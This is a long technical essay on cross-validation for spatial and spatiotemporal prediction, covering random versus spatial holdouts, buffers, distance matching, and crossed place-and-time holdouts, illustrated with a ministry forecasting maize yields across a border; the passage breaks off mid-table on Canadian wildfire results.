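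The study compared eight designs, using four tree-based methods with 120 settings each. The designs included random folds, spatial blocks of three sizes, clusters of places with similar climate and soil, and spatial blocks combined with four time periods. For each design, the study tested two kinds of final predictor. The "last fold" predictor comes from the final round of cross-validation, so it has not seen all the data. The "retrained" predictor uses the same settings but is fitted again to all the data from 2003–2018.

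The table shows the average difference between the AUC in cross-validation and the AUC on 1994–2002, and the rank correlation between the two AUCs across the 120 settings. A high correlation means that cross-validation ranked the settings in a similar order to their AUC on 1994–2002.

| Design | Difference, last fold | Difference, retrained | Correlation, last fold | Correlation, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
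| Random folds | 0.112 | 0.104 | −0.014 | −0.056 |
| Spatial blocks, 200 km | 0.072 | 0.069 | 0.039 | −0.001 |
| Spatial blocks, 422 km | 0.029 | 0.017 | 0.485 | 0.474 |
| Spatial blocks, 600 km | 0.038 | 0.033 | −0.333 | −0.318 |
| Similar environments | 0.014 | 0.015 | 0.414 | 0.377 |
| Blocks and periods, 200 km | 0.047 | 0.016 | 0.270 | 0.098 |
| Blocks and periods, 422 km | 0.022 | 0.027 | 0.238 | −0.065 |
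| Blocks and periods, 600 km | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.381 | 0.000 |

Random folds gave the least accurate estimates, off by more than 0.10. Adding time periods to the spatial blocks helped in some cases and hurt in others. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev suggest that the climate varied too little over those years for the periods to matter. The correlations vary too much to rank the designs firmly. With random folds, the correlation was 0.85 for one method and −0.47 for another. The study also covers only one species and one test period, and its records come from volunteers, so the sampled locations were not fixed.

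In the detailed results, retraining gave the smaller difference in six of the eight designs, which contradicts the abstract's claim that the last-fold predictors consistently had lower errors. The last-fold predictors did have the higher correlation in seven designs, which is not surprising because cross-validation had already scored each of them.

Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev worry that retraining on all the data brings spatial autocorrelation back in. That would distort a score on the data used for retraining, but not a score on a separate test period. The retrained predictors had an average AUC of about 0.74 under every design, while the last-fold averages ranged from 0.69 to 0.77, depending on the design and therefore on which data the final round left out. Retraining before the test is the better default because it tests the kind of predictor people would use.

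For the ministry, this means choosing the settings using data up to 2015, retraining on all of 2000–2015, and testing on 2016–2019. Before forecasting 2025, it should retrain once more on everything up to 2019. That final predictor will have no test score of its own, because it will have been trained on the test years.

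## Holding out places: spatial splits and the dispute over them

Before the ministry publishes yield estimates for the counties across the border, it wants to know how large the errors will be, but it has no yields from there to check the estimates against. It therefore has to set aside some of its own 200 counties, fit the predictor to the rest, and score it on the ones it set aside. A temporal holdout mostly requires choosing a date, but a spatial holdout requires deciding which counties to set aside together and how far they should be from the training counties. Researchers have argued for years about how to make those choices.

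### Blocks, buffers and regions

| Design | What the analyst holds out | What the analyst has to choose |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks | All records in one cell of a grid | Cell size, and how many cells make up a fold |
| Spatial clusters | A group of neighbouring records, found by an algorithm | Number of groups and the algorithm |
| Buffered leave-one-out | One record, while records near it go unused | Buffer distance |
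| Leave-one-disc-out | All records within a radius of one point, with a buffer around them | Radius and buffer distance |
| Leave-one-region-out | A country, river basin or national park | Which boundaries to use |
| Environmental clusters | Records with similar climate, soil or other inputs | Which inputs, and number of groups |

Grid lines don't follow terrain, so one cell can include populations on both banks of a river that have little to do with each other. Clusters usually have more sensible boundaries, but some algorithms draw them differently on each run. Regions with real borders are useful for practical questions, such as how well a bird model fitted in two national parks will predict in a third, but there are usually few of them. Environmental clusters group places by similar inputs rather than by location, so if the ministry holds out its hottest counties, some of them may still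 border a training county.

Blocks and clusters also leave some test records close to the training data. In a square block 100 km wide, 36% of the area lies within 10 km of the edge. A buffer solves this problem. *Estimating the Prediction Performance of Spatial Models via Spatial k-Fold Cross Validation* (Pohjankukka, Pahikkala and colleagues, 2017) describes the procedure. For each fold, the analyst deletes every training record within a distance r of any test record, fits the predictor to the rest, and predicts the fold. With r = 0, this is ordinary cross-validation.

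Deleting training records could by itself raise the error, so Pohjankukka and colleagues also deleted the same number of records at random. This had a negligible effect compared with deleting the nearby ones. Their three Finnish datasets covered how fast water drains through soil and how much forest harvesters damage the ground. Ordinary cross-validation gave estimates up to 40% more optimistic than the buffered version. Repeating the test with increasingly large buffers shows how the error changes with distance from the training data, which a forestry company could use to decide how densely to sample the soil.

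The usual guide to block size and buffer distance is the autocorrelation range. To find it, an analyst plots the semivariance,

γ(h) = ½ · E[(Z(s) − Z(s′))²], for places s and s′ a distance h apart,

which is small for neighbours and grows as they become less alike. The range is the distance at which the curve levels off. It depends on the quantity Z, and researchers disagree about whether to use the outcome, the inputs or the predictor's errors. In a study of African forests discussed below, the range was about 120 km for the outcome and 250–500 km for the inputs.

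Test records in a block as wide as the autocorrelation range can still be within that range of training records outside the block, because even the centre is only half a width from the edge. Such a block can still help considerably, since most of the resemblance between records disappears well before the range. Koldasbayeva and Zaytsev tested a migratory fish as well as the field gentian, and found that random folds overstated AUC by up to 0.16 and that blocking at the autocorrelation range removed most of this bias.

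Mahoney, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the performance of spatial cross-validation approaches*, compared the designs on 100 artificial landscapes of 50 by 50 cells. They defined the true error as the RMSE of a predictor fitted to one landscape and tested on the other 99, which averaged 0.715. They counted how often each design's estimate fell between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the true error.

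| Design | Mean estimate, all settings | Mean estimate, best setting | Estimates in the target range, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial clusters | 0.743 | 0.694 | 60% |
| Blocks | 0.664 | 0.738 | 61% |
| Leave-one-disc-out | 0.641 | 0.718 | 60% |
| Random folds | 0.440 | 0.475 | 2% |
| Buffered leave-one-out | 0.429 | 0.524 | 7% |

The best settings combined groups of neighbouring test records with a buffer. The centre of the test area was then 25% to 41% of the landscape's width from the training data, while the average autocorrelation range was 25% of the width. Even with these settings, about four in ten estimates missed the target.

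The poor result for buffered leave-one-out may be partly due to how the RMSE is calculated. Mahoney and colleagues describe cross-validation as averaging the scores of the folds. When each fold has one record, its RMSE is the absolute error for that record, so the average across folds is the mean absolute error. For normally distributed errors, this is about a fifth smaller than the RMSE over all records. Pooling all the predictions before computing the RMSE avoids this problem.

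The ranking also depends on how true error is defined. Mahoney and colleagues tested each predictor on new landscapes, where no test cell had a training cell nearby. If the goal had been to fill in missing cells on the original landscape, the true error would have been lower, and random folds might have come closer to it.

### The case against random splits

Two widely used maps of the biomass in tropical forests did well in validation, yet they show opposite regional patterns in central Africa. Ploton, Mortier and colleagues (2020), in *Spatial validation reveals poor predictive performance of large-scale ecological mapping models*, blamed the way researchers had validated them. The argument, which Roberts and colleagues had made for ecological data in general, has four premises:

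1. Records from nearby places resemble each other.
2. Under a random split, most test records have training records nearby.
3. A flexible predictor can exploit the resemblance even if its inputs have little to do with the outcome.
4. The places where people will use the predictions are mostly farther from the training records than the test records are.

It follows that the error under a random split is too low.

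Ploton and colleagues calculated the biomass of about 60,000 one-square-kilometre pixels from forest inventories of 11.8 million trees in five countries. They fitted a random forest, which averages many decision trees, to predict biomass from nine satellite variables and 27 climate and terrain variables. With ten random folds, R² was 0.53 and the RMSE was 56.5 tonnes per hectare. When they held out 44 spatial clusters in turn, R² fell to 0.14 and the RMSE rose to 77.5, not much better than the 82 they got by always predicting the mean of the training pixels.

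They then tested single pixels with buffers of increasing size. R² was 0.50 with no buffer, about 0.15 with a 50 km buffer, and close to zero with buffers over 100 km.

A second predictor, given only each pixel's coordinates, did about as well as the original at every buffer distance. Ploton and colleagues also predicted the coordinates from the satellite and environmental variables, with an error of only about 25 km. The inputs therefore contained enough information to locate a pixel roughly, and the predictor could use the biomass of the training pixels around it. This is strong evidence for the third premise. The usual check for spatial patterns in the errors would have missed the problem, because the errors under random folds had none.

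Roberts and colleagues add that random folds lead analysts to choose overly complex models, because these best exploit the similarity between neighbours. In their simulations and case studies, blocks were more appropriate than random folds almost every time the aim was to predict for new data or to find the true causes of an outcome. But they acknowledge that few earlier studies had shown that blocks make the error estimate more accurate, not just higher.

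They also warn that holding out a block can remove a whole range of inputs from training. If the ministry holds out its southern counties, it may also hold out every county with a July average above 24 °C. The predictor then has to extrapolate, so the test will overstate its error for places whose inputs fall within the training range. They recommend choosing blocks that leave the full range of inputs in the training data, unless the analyst wants to test extrapolation.

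### The reply: a map is a population

Wadoux, Heuvelink and colleagues (2021), in *Spatial cross-validation is not the right way to evaluate map accuracy*, reject the fourth premise as a general rule. They start from the definition of a map's error. If a map has N cells, with prediction ŷ_i and true value y_i in cell i, then its error is

RMSE = √( (1/N) · Σ (ŷ_i − y_i)² ).

This is a fact about one finite population of cells, like the average height of a country's adults. Statisticians estimate such quantities from a probability sample, in which every cell has a known, positive chance of selection. The sample gives an unbiased estimate of the mean squared error, and valid confidence intervals, whatever the predictor and however strong the autocorrelation. Some of the selected cells will be next to training cells, which is appropriate because some of the map's cells are too.

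A spatial split scores only predictions made far from any training record. Wadoux and colleagues argue that it is meant both to keep the test data away from the training data and to avoid extrapolation, and they see no way to reconcile these aims.

To demonstrate this, they treated an existing biomass map of a 928 by 1,642 km part of the Amazon basin as the truth. They drew 500 training cells, fitted a random forest with 28 inputs, and compared several estimates of its error with the actual error over the whole map. They repeated this 500 times for each of three patterns of training cells.

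| Training cells | Separate probability sample | Random folds | Spatial clusters | Buffered leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular grid | Unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Error too high | Error far too high |
| Scattered at random | Unbiased | Nearly unbiased | Error too high | Error far too high |
| Clustered | Unbiased | Error too low | Error too high | Error far too high |

The buffer was 350 km, slightly more than the autocorrelation range of the biomass. With 500 training cells scattered at random over an area of this size, the average distance from a map cell to the nearest training cell is about 28 km. The buffered test therefore required the model to predict from training cells more than ten times as far away as was typical for the map. For a test cell near the centre of the area, the buffer also removed about a quarter of the training cells.

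The Amazon result is compatible with Ploton and colleagues' finding about central Africa. Their inventory plots form dense clusters with large unsampled areas between them, and Wadoux and colleagues agree that random folds are too optimistic for clustered data. Satellite inputs also probably predict the Amazon study's "true" biomass better than they predict Ploton and colleagues' field measurements, because that biomass was itself the output of a model that used satellite images.

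To take a probability sample, the ministry would have to choose counties across the border at random and pay for yield surveys there. It could group the counties by rainfall and temperature and draw some from each group, which would cover varied conditions while keeping each county's chance of selection known. The estimate would be unbiased but, with a dozen or so counties, very imprecise. The surveys would also measure only current harvests, not those of 2000–2019.

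### Matching the split to the map

Milà and colleagues (2022) proposed that the distance between test and training records should match the distance between the places on the map and the training records, even if the test and training records are then not independent. Their method, nearest-neighbour distance matching, holds out one record at a time and removes just enough of its neighbours to match these distances. Linnenbrink, Milà and colleagues (2024), in *kNNDM CV*, adapted the method to k folds for use on large datasets. With 4,000 clustered records, this cut the computing time from 4.8 days to 1.2 minutes.

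The method compares two curves. G_map(r) is the share of prediction places that have a training record within distance r. G_cv(r) is the share of held-out records that have a training record within distance r when their fold is the test set. The Wasserstein statistic is the area between the curves,

W = ∫ |G_cv(r) − G_map(r)| dr,

and has the same unit as r. If there are equally many held-out records and prediction places, W is simply the average difference between the two lists of distances after sorting each from shortest to longest.

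The algorithm has five steps:

1. Measure the distance from each training record to the nearest other training record, and from each prediction place to the nearest training record.
2. Test whether the training records are significantly closer to each other than the prediction places are to them. If not, use random folds.
3. Otherwise, group the training records into q spatial clusters, for up to 100 values of q between the number of folds and the number of records.
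4. For each q, merge the clusters into k folds. The algorithm orders the clusters along the direction in which the records are most spread out and puts neighbouring clusters in different folds.
5. Calculate W for each arrangement and keep the one with the smallest value.

For example, suppose eight counties with yield records lie along a road, with centres at 0, 10, 40, 50, 200, 210, 240 and 250 km. The ministry wants predictions for eight other counties at 20, 70, 80, 90, 100, 170, 280 and 290 km. Their distances to the nearest county with records, from shortest to longest, are 10, 20, 30, 30, 30, 40, 40 and 50 km. Each county with records has another only 10 km away, so step 2 finds clustering. With two folds, the main candidates are as follows.

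| Clusters (q) | One fold (km) | Other fold (km) | Distances from test to training (km) | W (km) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0, 40, 200, 240 | 10, 50, 210, 250 | All 10 | 21.25 |
| 4 | 0, 10, 200, 210 | 40, 50, 240, 250 | Four of 30, four of 40 | 6.25 |
| 2 | 0, 10, 40, 50 | 200, 210, 240, 250 | 150 to 200 | 143.75 |

The algorithm chooses the four clusters. Separating every pair of neighbours would test predictions that span 10 km, but most of the real ones span 30 km or more. Holding out a whole end of the road would test predictions that span at least 150 km, which nobody needs.

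The method doesn't help the ministry if the places where it needs predictions are farther from its records than any held-out records can be from the rest. If it wanted predictions for counties 400 km beyond the end of this road, even holding out all the records at one end would be too easy a test.

Linnenbrink and colleagues tested the method on an artificial outcome calculated from climate data for the Iberian Peninsula. They drew 100 training points in each of five patterns, from regular to strongly clustered, and repeated each draw 100 times. Distance matching gave reasonably reliable estimates for all five patterns, although the estimates varied more for strongly clustered points. Random folds worked well for random points but failed for clustered ones. Folds made from spatial clusters generally overestimated the error, except for the RMSE when the points were strongly clustered.

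In a further test, Linnenbrink and colleagues kept all the candidate splits, including the bad ones. Splits with a larger W tended to misestimate the error by more, and for the RMSE, W explained 66% of the variance in that mistake. An analyst can therefore use W as a partial warning of a bad estimate before seeing any score.

*The CAST package for training and assessment of spatial prediction models* (Meyer, Milà and colleagues, 2024) applies distance matching to a map of plant diversity in South America. The survey plots lie in a few clusters, so random folds mostly test how well the predictor works close to the plots. Distance matching gave a worse score than random folds. The final predictor trains on all the plots under either design, so the map changes only if the folds lead the analyst to choose different settings or inputs.

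### Four sampling patterns compared

Linnenbrink, Nowosad and Meyer (2026), in *Moving beyond spatial and random cross-validation in environmental modelling*, reran the Amazon experiment with the same map and 28 inputs. They kept the random and clustered patterns of training points and added two others, one in which the points missed some parts of the area and one in which they all came from a separate region. They repeated each pattern 100 times.

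They also used W to measure how much extrapolation a map requires, by comparing the distances between neighbouring training points with the distances from the map's cells to the training points. In the road example, W is 21.25 km. In the simulation, W was smallest for random points, rose as the points became more clustered, and was largest when they came from a separate region. There was no natural boundary between interpolation and extrapolation.

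| Training points | Random folds | Spatial blocks | Distance matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scattered at random | Distances about right | Distances far too long, error overestimated | Reliable |
| Some areas missed | Distances too short | Distances too long | Reliable |
| Clustered | Distances too short, error underestimated | Distances too long | Reliable |
| Separate region | Distances far too short, error underestimated | Distances closer, error still underestimated | Distances closer, error still underestimated |

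The last row matters most to the ministry, whose prediction domain lies entirely across the border. Matching distances did not make the estimate in that row reliable. The new region also had inputs unlike those in training, so the condition in the theorem by Wang and colleagues still failed.

An analyst can instead match distances between inputs, but records from the training region may be too similar to one another to reproduce the distances to the new region. In the soil example, if all 200 home counties had loam, no split of them would show how badly the predictor does on sand.

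In the 2026 study, Linnenbrink and colleagues limit the claim of accuracy to cells whose inputs differ from the training inputs within the range of differences that occurred during cross-validation. These cells form the area of applicability, where the predictor has had similar examples to learn from. In the simulation, the estimated error was closer to the true error within this area. Random folds make the area much smaller because their test records closely resemble the training records, so an excellent score from random folds may be accurate, but only for a small part of the map.

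The choice of folds has greatly changed the scores of published maps. The 2026 study cites work by Ludwig and colleagues on two global maps. R² for the abundance of nematodes, tiny worms in the soil, was 0.46 with random folds and 0.19 with spatial ones. For specific leaf area, the area of a leaf divided by its dry weight, R² was 0.62 with random folds and 0.30 with spatial ones. Which score is closer to the truth depends on how the sampling sites are spread over the world, and large gaps between them would favour the lower scores.

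### What the two sides still dispute

Neither side questions the value of a probability sample. Linnenbrink and colleagues call it the only unbiased way to estimate a map's accuracy. Wadoux and colleagues accept that random folds overestimate accuracy when records are clustered. Roberts and colleagues warned about extrapolation four years before Wadoux and colleagues made it their main objection. In the later simulations, too, spatial splits underestimate accuracy when the training records are well spread.

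They disagree about how to handle clustered records when nobody can collect a new sample, which is usually the case. In the Amazon experiment, spatial splits estimated the true error less accurately than random folds did, even for clustered cells, so Wadoux and colleagues advise against using spatial splits at all. The Iberian results suggest that which method is more accurate depends on how strongly the records are clustered.

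de Bruin, Brus and colleagues (2022), in *Dealing with clustered samples for assessing map accuracy by cross-validation*, a team that included Wadoux, tried giving the records different weights according to how densely an area was sampled. By Linnenbrink and colleagues' account, the results were still considerably too high or too low under some patterns. Distance matching has done better so far, but much of the evidence comes from its inventors' own simulations on two areas.

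Researchers also disagree about whether a predictor has an accuracy separate from that of a particular map. Wadoux and colleagues say that researchers who claim to validate a model rather than a map have never explained the difference. Rolf, and Mahoney and colleagues, think there is a difference, since people also build predictors for regions they have not yet chosen. Wadoux and colleagues have a point, because there is no single true error to estimate without a defined set of places. But the ministry may reasonably want to know how its predictor will do in a new country before deciding which country to offer it to. A curve of error against distance, like the one Pohjankukka and colleagues propose, is more useful for that than any single figure.

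In *Fine-resolution land-use segmentation and synthetic image–label augmentation in the Kathmandu Valley*, Parajuli, Dahal and Dahal (2026) report both random and spatial scores and treat them as bounds on the true performance. They trained five neural networks to label land use in 408 satellite scenes and scored them by the average overlap, from 0 to 1, between the predicted and actual area of each class. Changing from random folds to blocks of neighbouring scenes reduced the score by up to 0.095, more than the difference between the networks.

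Part of that drop may come from differences between the test blocks. Homes covered 31% of the land in one block and 74% in another, and one block had almost no river. The true performance can also fall outside the range between the two scores. In the 2026 simulation, random folds and spatial blocks both underestimated the error when the training points came from a separate region.

### The same years, and what they share

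To measure the effect of place alone, the ministry can hold out a block of counties, train on the other counties' records from 2000–2019, and test on the held-out counties' records from those same years. Testing on later years would mix the effect of time with the effect of place.

The training and test data should also have a similar mix of years. If the held-out counties began keeping records only in 2010, their test data would cover the second half of the period, while the training data would cover all of it. Restricting the training data to 2010–2019 would restore the match but discard half the years of training data.

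The drawback of this design is that the held-out counties cover the same years as the training counties. In 2012, say, a drought cut yields everywhere and the price of fertiliser doubled. If any of the inputs identify the year, the predictor can learn the effect of 2012 from the training counties, as the crude predictor did for East and West. Roberts and colleagues make the general point that test data lose independence if they are close to the training data in any respect, including time. A spatial buffer doesn't help here, because a national price affects a county 500 km away as much as a neighbouring one.

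In Yuval and Rosset's model, Y = g(X) + u_s + v_t + noise, suppose the predictor has learned g and can also recover the year effect v_t for any year in training. Its mean squared error is then

σ_u² + σ_e² for a new county in a seen year, and

σ_u² + σ_v² + σ_e² for a new county in a new year,

where σ_u, σ_v and σ_e are the standard deviations of the county effect, the year effect and the noise. If these are 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 tonnes, the RMSE is 0.94 in the same-year test and 1.12 in a new year, even without any shift.

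Whether the lower figure is fair depends on what the ministry wants to predict. It is too optimistic for 2025, because no yields from that year are available. To reconstruct the yields of 2000–2019 across the border, the ministry may use what it learns about each year from its own counties, but only some of that applies to the foreign counties. The drought of 2012 probably affected them too, while a change in the home country's fertiliser subsidy did not. Held-out home counties share both events with the training counties, so the test can be too easy even for reconstruction, however far apart the counties are.

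The ministry can check how much of the predictor's score comes from the shared years by comparing it with a simpler rule, which predicts for each held-out county the average yield of the training counties in the same year. This rule does for time what Ploton and colleagues' coordinates-only predictor does for space. If the rule does almost as well as the predictor, the predictor may have learned little about how rain and heat affect maize.

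Using the same years for training and testing matters less when outcomes change slowly. Ploton and colleagues combined inventories from the early 2000s to the 2010s with satellite images averaged over 2000–2010. A single dry year probably made little difference to their result for mature forest. Maize yields respond to every season, so a same-year test can hide much more error.

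## Crossing the two holdouts to separate their effects

Forecasting 2025 across the border combines a new place with a new year, so neither a temporal nor a spatial holdout alone can reproduce it. The ministry can estimate how much each change adds to the error by holding out both counties and years, then scoring one predictor on each combination of seen and held-out counties and years.

### One predictor, four test sets

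The ministry sets aside 40 of its 200 counties, in blocks, and the years 2016–2019 in every county. That leaves 2,560 records, from 160 counties in 2000–2015. It holds out a tenth of these for testing, trains the predictor once on the other 2,304, and scores it on four test sets that share no records.

| | 2000–2015 | 2016–2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The 160 training counties | 256 records, error E_0 | 640 records, error E_T |
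| The 40 held-out counties | 640 records, error E_S | 160 records, error E_TS |

Subtracting one error in this table from another is fair only if both sets in the lower row cover the same 40 counties and both sets in the right-hand column cover the same four years.

A random tenth makes an easy first test set, because the training data include neighbouring counties' yields from the same year. The ministry could instead hold out a different block of neighbouring counties each year, which removes the most similar training examples and raises E_0. This choice affects the time and place gaps alike, since both are measured from E_0.

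The 40 counties and four years are also only one possible choice of holdout. The ministry can repeat the procedure with other blocks of counties and earlier cutoffs, then average the results. Each repetition requires training a new predictor, but all four errors within a repetition still come from the same predictor.

### Why two separate validations do not give comparable gaps

Many studies run temporal and spatial validation separately and train a different predictor for each. In the ministry's case, the temporal test would use a predictor trained on 200 counties up to 2015, and the spatial test one trained on 160 counties up to 2019. Both predictors have 3,200 training records, but the first set covers 40 more counties and the second covers four more years. Any difference between their errors therefore reflects the training sets as well as the tests. A third predictor, for new counties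 in new years, could use only 2,560 records. Its error would be higher partly because it had less data, and this could be mistaken for extra error from changing place and time together.

*FLUXtrapolation* (2026), a benchmark on ecosystem fluxes such as a forest's uptake of carbon dioxide, uses different sets of sites for its temporal and spatial tests. The temporal test trains on data from 2015–2018 and tests on data from 2019–2022, using only sites with at least five years of data and observations in 2018. The spatial test assigns each site at random to training or testing. Sites with long records may be easier to predict than the rest, so subtracting one test's error from the other's would not isolate the effect of place.

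*A global mobile network coverage raster product at 1km resolution, 1999--2030* (2026) warns readers about comparing temporal and spatial holdout scores. Models trained on data up to 2015 and tested on later years had AUCs of 0.944 for 2G coverage, 0.926 for 3G and 0.891 for 4G, which matched or exceeded the scores for unseen countries. These results do not show that the model is better in time than in space, because the two validations trained different models and scored them on different rows. The paper reaches the same conclusion for a weaker reason, that the later years come from countries already in the training data, but this is true of every temporal test.

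Equalising the number of training records helps, but the numbers of places and years matter too. If the ministry has to train separate predictors, it should give each the same number of counties and the same number of years.

Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026), in *CONTROLLEDSHIFTS*, kept the training size constant in a different field, predicting the paths of road users. They split the same 45,000 or so traffic scenes in several ways, including a random split for reference, and always used 70% for training. With the random split, the best of six end points predicted by one model, Wayformer, missed by 2.33 metres on average. When they held out the scenes with the largest number of irrelevant road users, and deleted those road users from the held-out scenes, the average miss was 2.94 metres.

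Training set size cannot explain that increase, but Navarro and colleagues go too far in attributing all such differences to the shift. The held-out scenes may be harder for any model, and the two training sets contain different scenes. Evaluating one predictor on every test set removes the second problem but not the first.

### Gaps, interaction and attribution

The four errors give three gaps, all measured from E_0:

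- temporal gap: G_T = E_T − E_0
- spatial gap: G_S = E_S − E_0
- joint gap: G_TS = E_TS − E_0

The interaction is the part of the joint gap that the other two do not account for:

I = G_TS − G_T − G_S = E_TS − E_T − E_S + E_0.

For scores such as R², where higher is better, the subtractions run the other way. Suppose a predictor has these errors:

| | Seen time | New time | Cost of new time |
|---|---|---|---|
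| Seen place | 10 | 13 | 3 |
| New place | 16 | 21 | 5 |
| Cost of new place | 6 | 8 | |

The temporal gap is 3 points, the spatial gap is 6 and the joint gap is 11, so the interaction is 2. A new time adds 3 points to the error in old places and 5 in new ones. The 11 points can therefore be divided between time and place in two arithmetically correct ways, depending on which the analyst changes first. Changing the time first gives 3 to time and 8 to place, while changing the place first gives 5 to time and 6 to place.

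The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result between contributors, averages over the possible orders. With two factors, the shares are

A_T = ½ · [(E_T − E_0) + (E_TS − E_S)] = G_T + I/2,

A_S = ½ · [(E_S − E_0) + (E_TS − E_T)] = G_S + I/2.

Here the rule assigns (3 + 5)/2 = 4 to time and (6 + 8)/2 = 7 to place, for a total of 11. It splits the interaction equally by convention, and the resulting 4 is not the effect of time in either region. The ministry needs the figure 3 if it forecasts only its own counties and 5 if it forecasts only across the border.

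The interaction can be positive when the predictor has information about familiar places that limits the harm from changes over time. In the counties it was trained on, the ministry's predictor can use past yields, so a change in how new hybrids respond to heat does limited harm. In new counties it has only weather and soil data, and the same change does more harm. The interaction can be negative when changes over time affect something the predictor uses only in familiar places. For example, it may have learned a correction for each training county that goes out of date when farmers change crops. New counties avoid this added error because the predictor never had corrections for them.

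The interaction also depends on the scale of measurement. In the example, a new time multiplies the error by 1.30 in old places and by 1.31 in new ones, so the effect of time, measured as a ratio, is almost the same in both.

In Yuval and Rosset's model, let the standard deviations of the county effects, year effects and noise again be 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 tonnes, and suppose the predictor has learned everything except the effects of new counties and new years. Its mean squared error is then 0.25 when neither is new, 0.61 in a new year, 0.89 in a new county and 1.25 when both are new. The gaps from the first error are 0.36, 0.64 and 1.00, so the interaction is zero. If we take square roots, the errors become 0.50, 0.78, 0.94 and 1.12, and the interaction is about −0.1. Because the interaction depends on the loss, analysts should name the loss whenever they report an interaction. These gaps can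 all arise without a distribution shift, as before.

If 2016–2019 were harder years by the same amount in every county, the temporal gap would be too large. The interaction would be unaffected, because the extra difficulty would raise E_T and E_TS equally and cancel out. But the interaction combines four estimates, so it is noisier than a gap. If each error in the example had an independent standard error of 0.5, the interaction of 2 would have a standard error of 1.

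### Data in which place and time change together

Some datasets cannot fill all four test sets. Suppose the western half of the ministry's counties kept records only in 2000–2009 and the eastern half only in 2010–2019. A predictor trained on the west can be tested in the east, but only when both the place and the time are new. The ministry could hold out 2008 and 2009 in the west to measure the effect of time there. It could subtract this effect from the eastern error only by assuming that error rises with time equally in both halves and keeps rising at the same rate for ten years. The ministry cannot test either assumption with its records.

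International surveys can create the same problem, because countries hold them in different years. The surveys behind the African wealth dataset of Koh and colleagues ran from 2009 to 2016, so a test on unseen countries may also change the year. Countries with two or more surveys are especially useful for separating the effects. Before training, an analyst can count the records for each country and year and check that all four test sets would contain several countries and several years.

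In other cases the data would allow a separation but the published split does not provide it. Malinin, Gal and colleagues (2021), in *Shifts*, released 10 million weather records from September 2018 to September 2019, covering all types of climate. One task is to predict air temperature from 123 meteorological features. The standard split changes the dates and the climates together:

| Set | Dates | Climates | RMSE (°C) |
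|---|---|---|---|
| Training | September 2018 to 8 April 2019 | Tropical, dry, mild temperate | |
| Ordinary test | Same | Same | 1.52 |
| Shifted development | 8 July to 1 September 2019 | Snow | 2.12 |
| Shifted test | 14 May to 8 July 2019 | Snow and polar | 2.37 |

The errors come from an ensemble of ten models. The rise of 0.85 degrees from the ordinary to the shifted test is a joint gap, and the table doesn't show how much of it comes from the season and how much from the climate. Comparing the two shifted sets doesn't separate the two effects either, because their dates also differ and only one includes polar climates.

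This split suits its purpose of testing whether models recognise when they are likely to be wrong. Malinin and colleagues also provide tools for dividing the data differently. Researchers could use them to score the same ten trained models on records from the training climates in May to July and on records from the snow and polar climates in September to April. These two errors would complete the set of four without retraining. The time gap would still measure a change of season, not how a predictor degrades over several years, because the data cover only one year.

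### Leave-location-and-time-out

Leave-location-and-time-out cross-validation tests a model only on new places at new times. *A review of regularised estimation methods and cross-validation in spatiotemporal statistics* (2024) takes the name from a 2018 paper by Meyer and colleagues. In each round, the analyst removes one block of places from the training data entirely and one block of time from all the other places. *mlr3spatiotempcv* (2021), on a software package of that name, describes the procedure as drawing a test set first and then deleting every training record that shares a location or a time point with it.

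If the ministry tests on 40 counties in 2016–2019, this procedure uses 160 records for testing and discards 1,280 others, 640 from new years in old counties and 640 from old years in new counties. Scoring the same predictor on these two discarded sets would give E_T and E_S without more training, so an analyst who already uses this method lacks only a test set for E_0. The package also picks its test times at random, which can leave years after the tested ones in the training data. To test forecasts, the ministry would have to delete those years too.

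Other methods with similar names test something much easier. *Inference for extreme spatial temperature events in a changing climate* (2021), a study of Ireland, crossed 30 groups of neighbouring stations with three sets of summer weeks and held out one of the 90 combinations at a time. The training data still included the held-out stations' records from other weeks and other stations' records from the held-out weeks, so by the definitions used here, every held-out record came from a seen place and a seen time. Such folds suit gap-filling, and the ministry could use them to estimate E_0.

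Holding out only locations is sometimes the right test, even though it is easier than holding out both locations and times. Watson, Reid and colleagues (2020), in *Prediction & Model Evaluation for Space-Time Data*, studied air pollution during the 2008 California wildfires, where the task was to estimate pollution between monitors. They recommend holding out one location at a time for this task. Leave-location-and-time-out would also remove the other monitors' readings for the test days, which anyone drawing the map would have.

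In *Evaluation Procedures for Forecasting with Spatio-Temporal Data*, Oliveira, Torgo and Santos Costa (2018) compared many procedures for estimating forecast error, using 96 artificial datasets and 17 real ones on air pollution, weather and soil. They trained a linear regression and a random forest on the first 80% of each dataset's time period and treated the error on the last 20% as the true error. They checked how closely each procedure estimated that error from the first 80% alone.

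On the real data, ordinary cross-validation underestimated the error in more than 75% of cases. Holding out groups of places while keeping all times also gave error estimates that were too low. Procedures that held out blocks of time were less prone to underestimating the error. The table gives average ranks for five of the nine cross-validation procedures, with lower ranks for more accurate estimates.

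| Held out in each round | Linear regression | Random forest |
|---|---|---|
| Random records | 4.35 | 6.59 |
| Groups of places, all times | 4.53 | 5.00 |
| Blocks of time, all places | 5.29 | 4.00 |
| Blocks of time in groups of places | 3.94 | 4.41 |
| Same, with leave-location-and-time-out | 5.12 | 4.41 |

Holding out random records gave the least accurate estimates for the random forest but fairly good ones for linear regression, perhaps because a linear model is less able to copy neighbouring records. Most differences between procedures were not statistically significant, and the 17 real datasets come from only seven sources.

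Oliveira and colleagues conclude that respecting time seems more important than respecting space. That holds for their task, because the true error they compared estimates against always came from future data at known locations. In the ministry's notation, that error is E_T. Leave-location-and-time-out estimates E_TS, so its middling rank in their comparison is no evidence against it as a test for new places. They left forecasts for new locations to future work. Even a location missing from training wasn't entirely new in their real-data experiments, because the predictors took its last seven measurements as inputs. Counties across the border that never kept records have no such measurements.

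### Three of the four scores: Canadian wildfires

*DailyWildfireCAN* (2026) comes close to a full crossed holdout. The task is to predict which 90-metre pixels a fire will newly burn the next day. The benchmark groups Canadian fires into ten regional clusters and holds out two of them, one in the west and one in the east, along with all of 2024. Training uses the other clusters in 2017–2023, excluding fires within 50 km of the held-out ones.

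The table shows the area under the precision–recall curve (higher is better). The U-Net is a neural network. The dilation rule, which is not learned, expands the fire by one pixel in every direction.

| Test set | Fires | U-Net | Dilation rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seen regions, new year | 304 | 0.285 | 0.164 |
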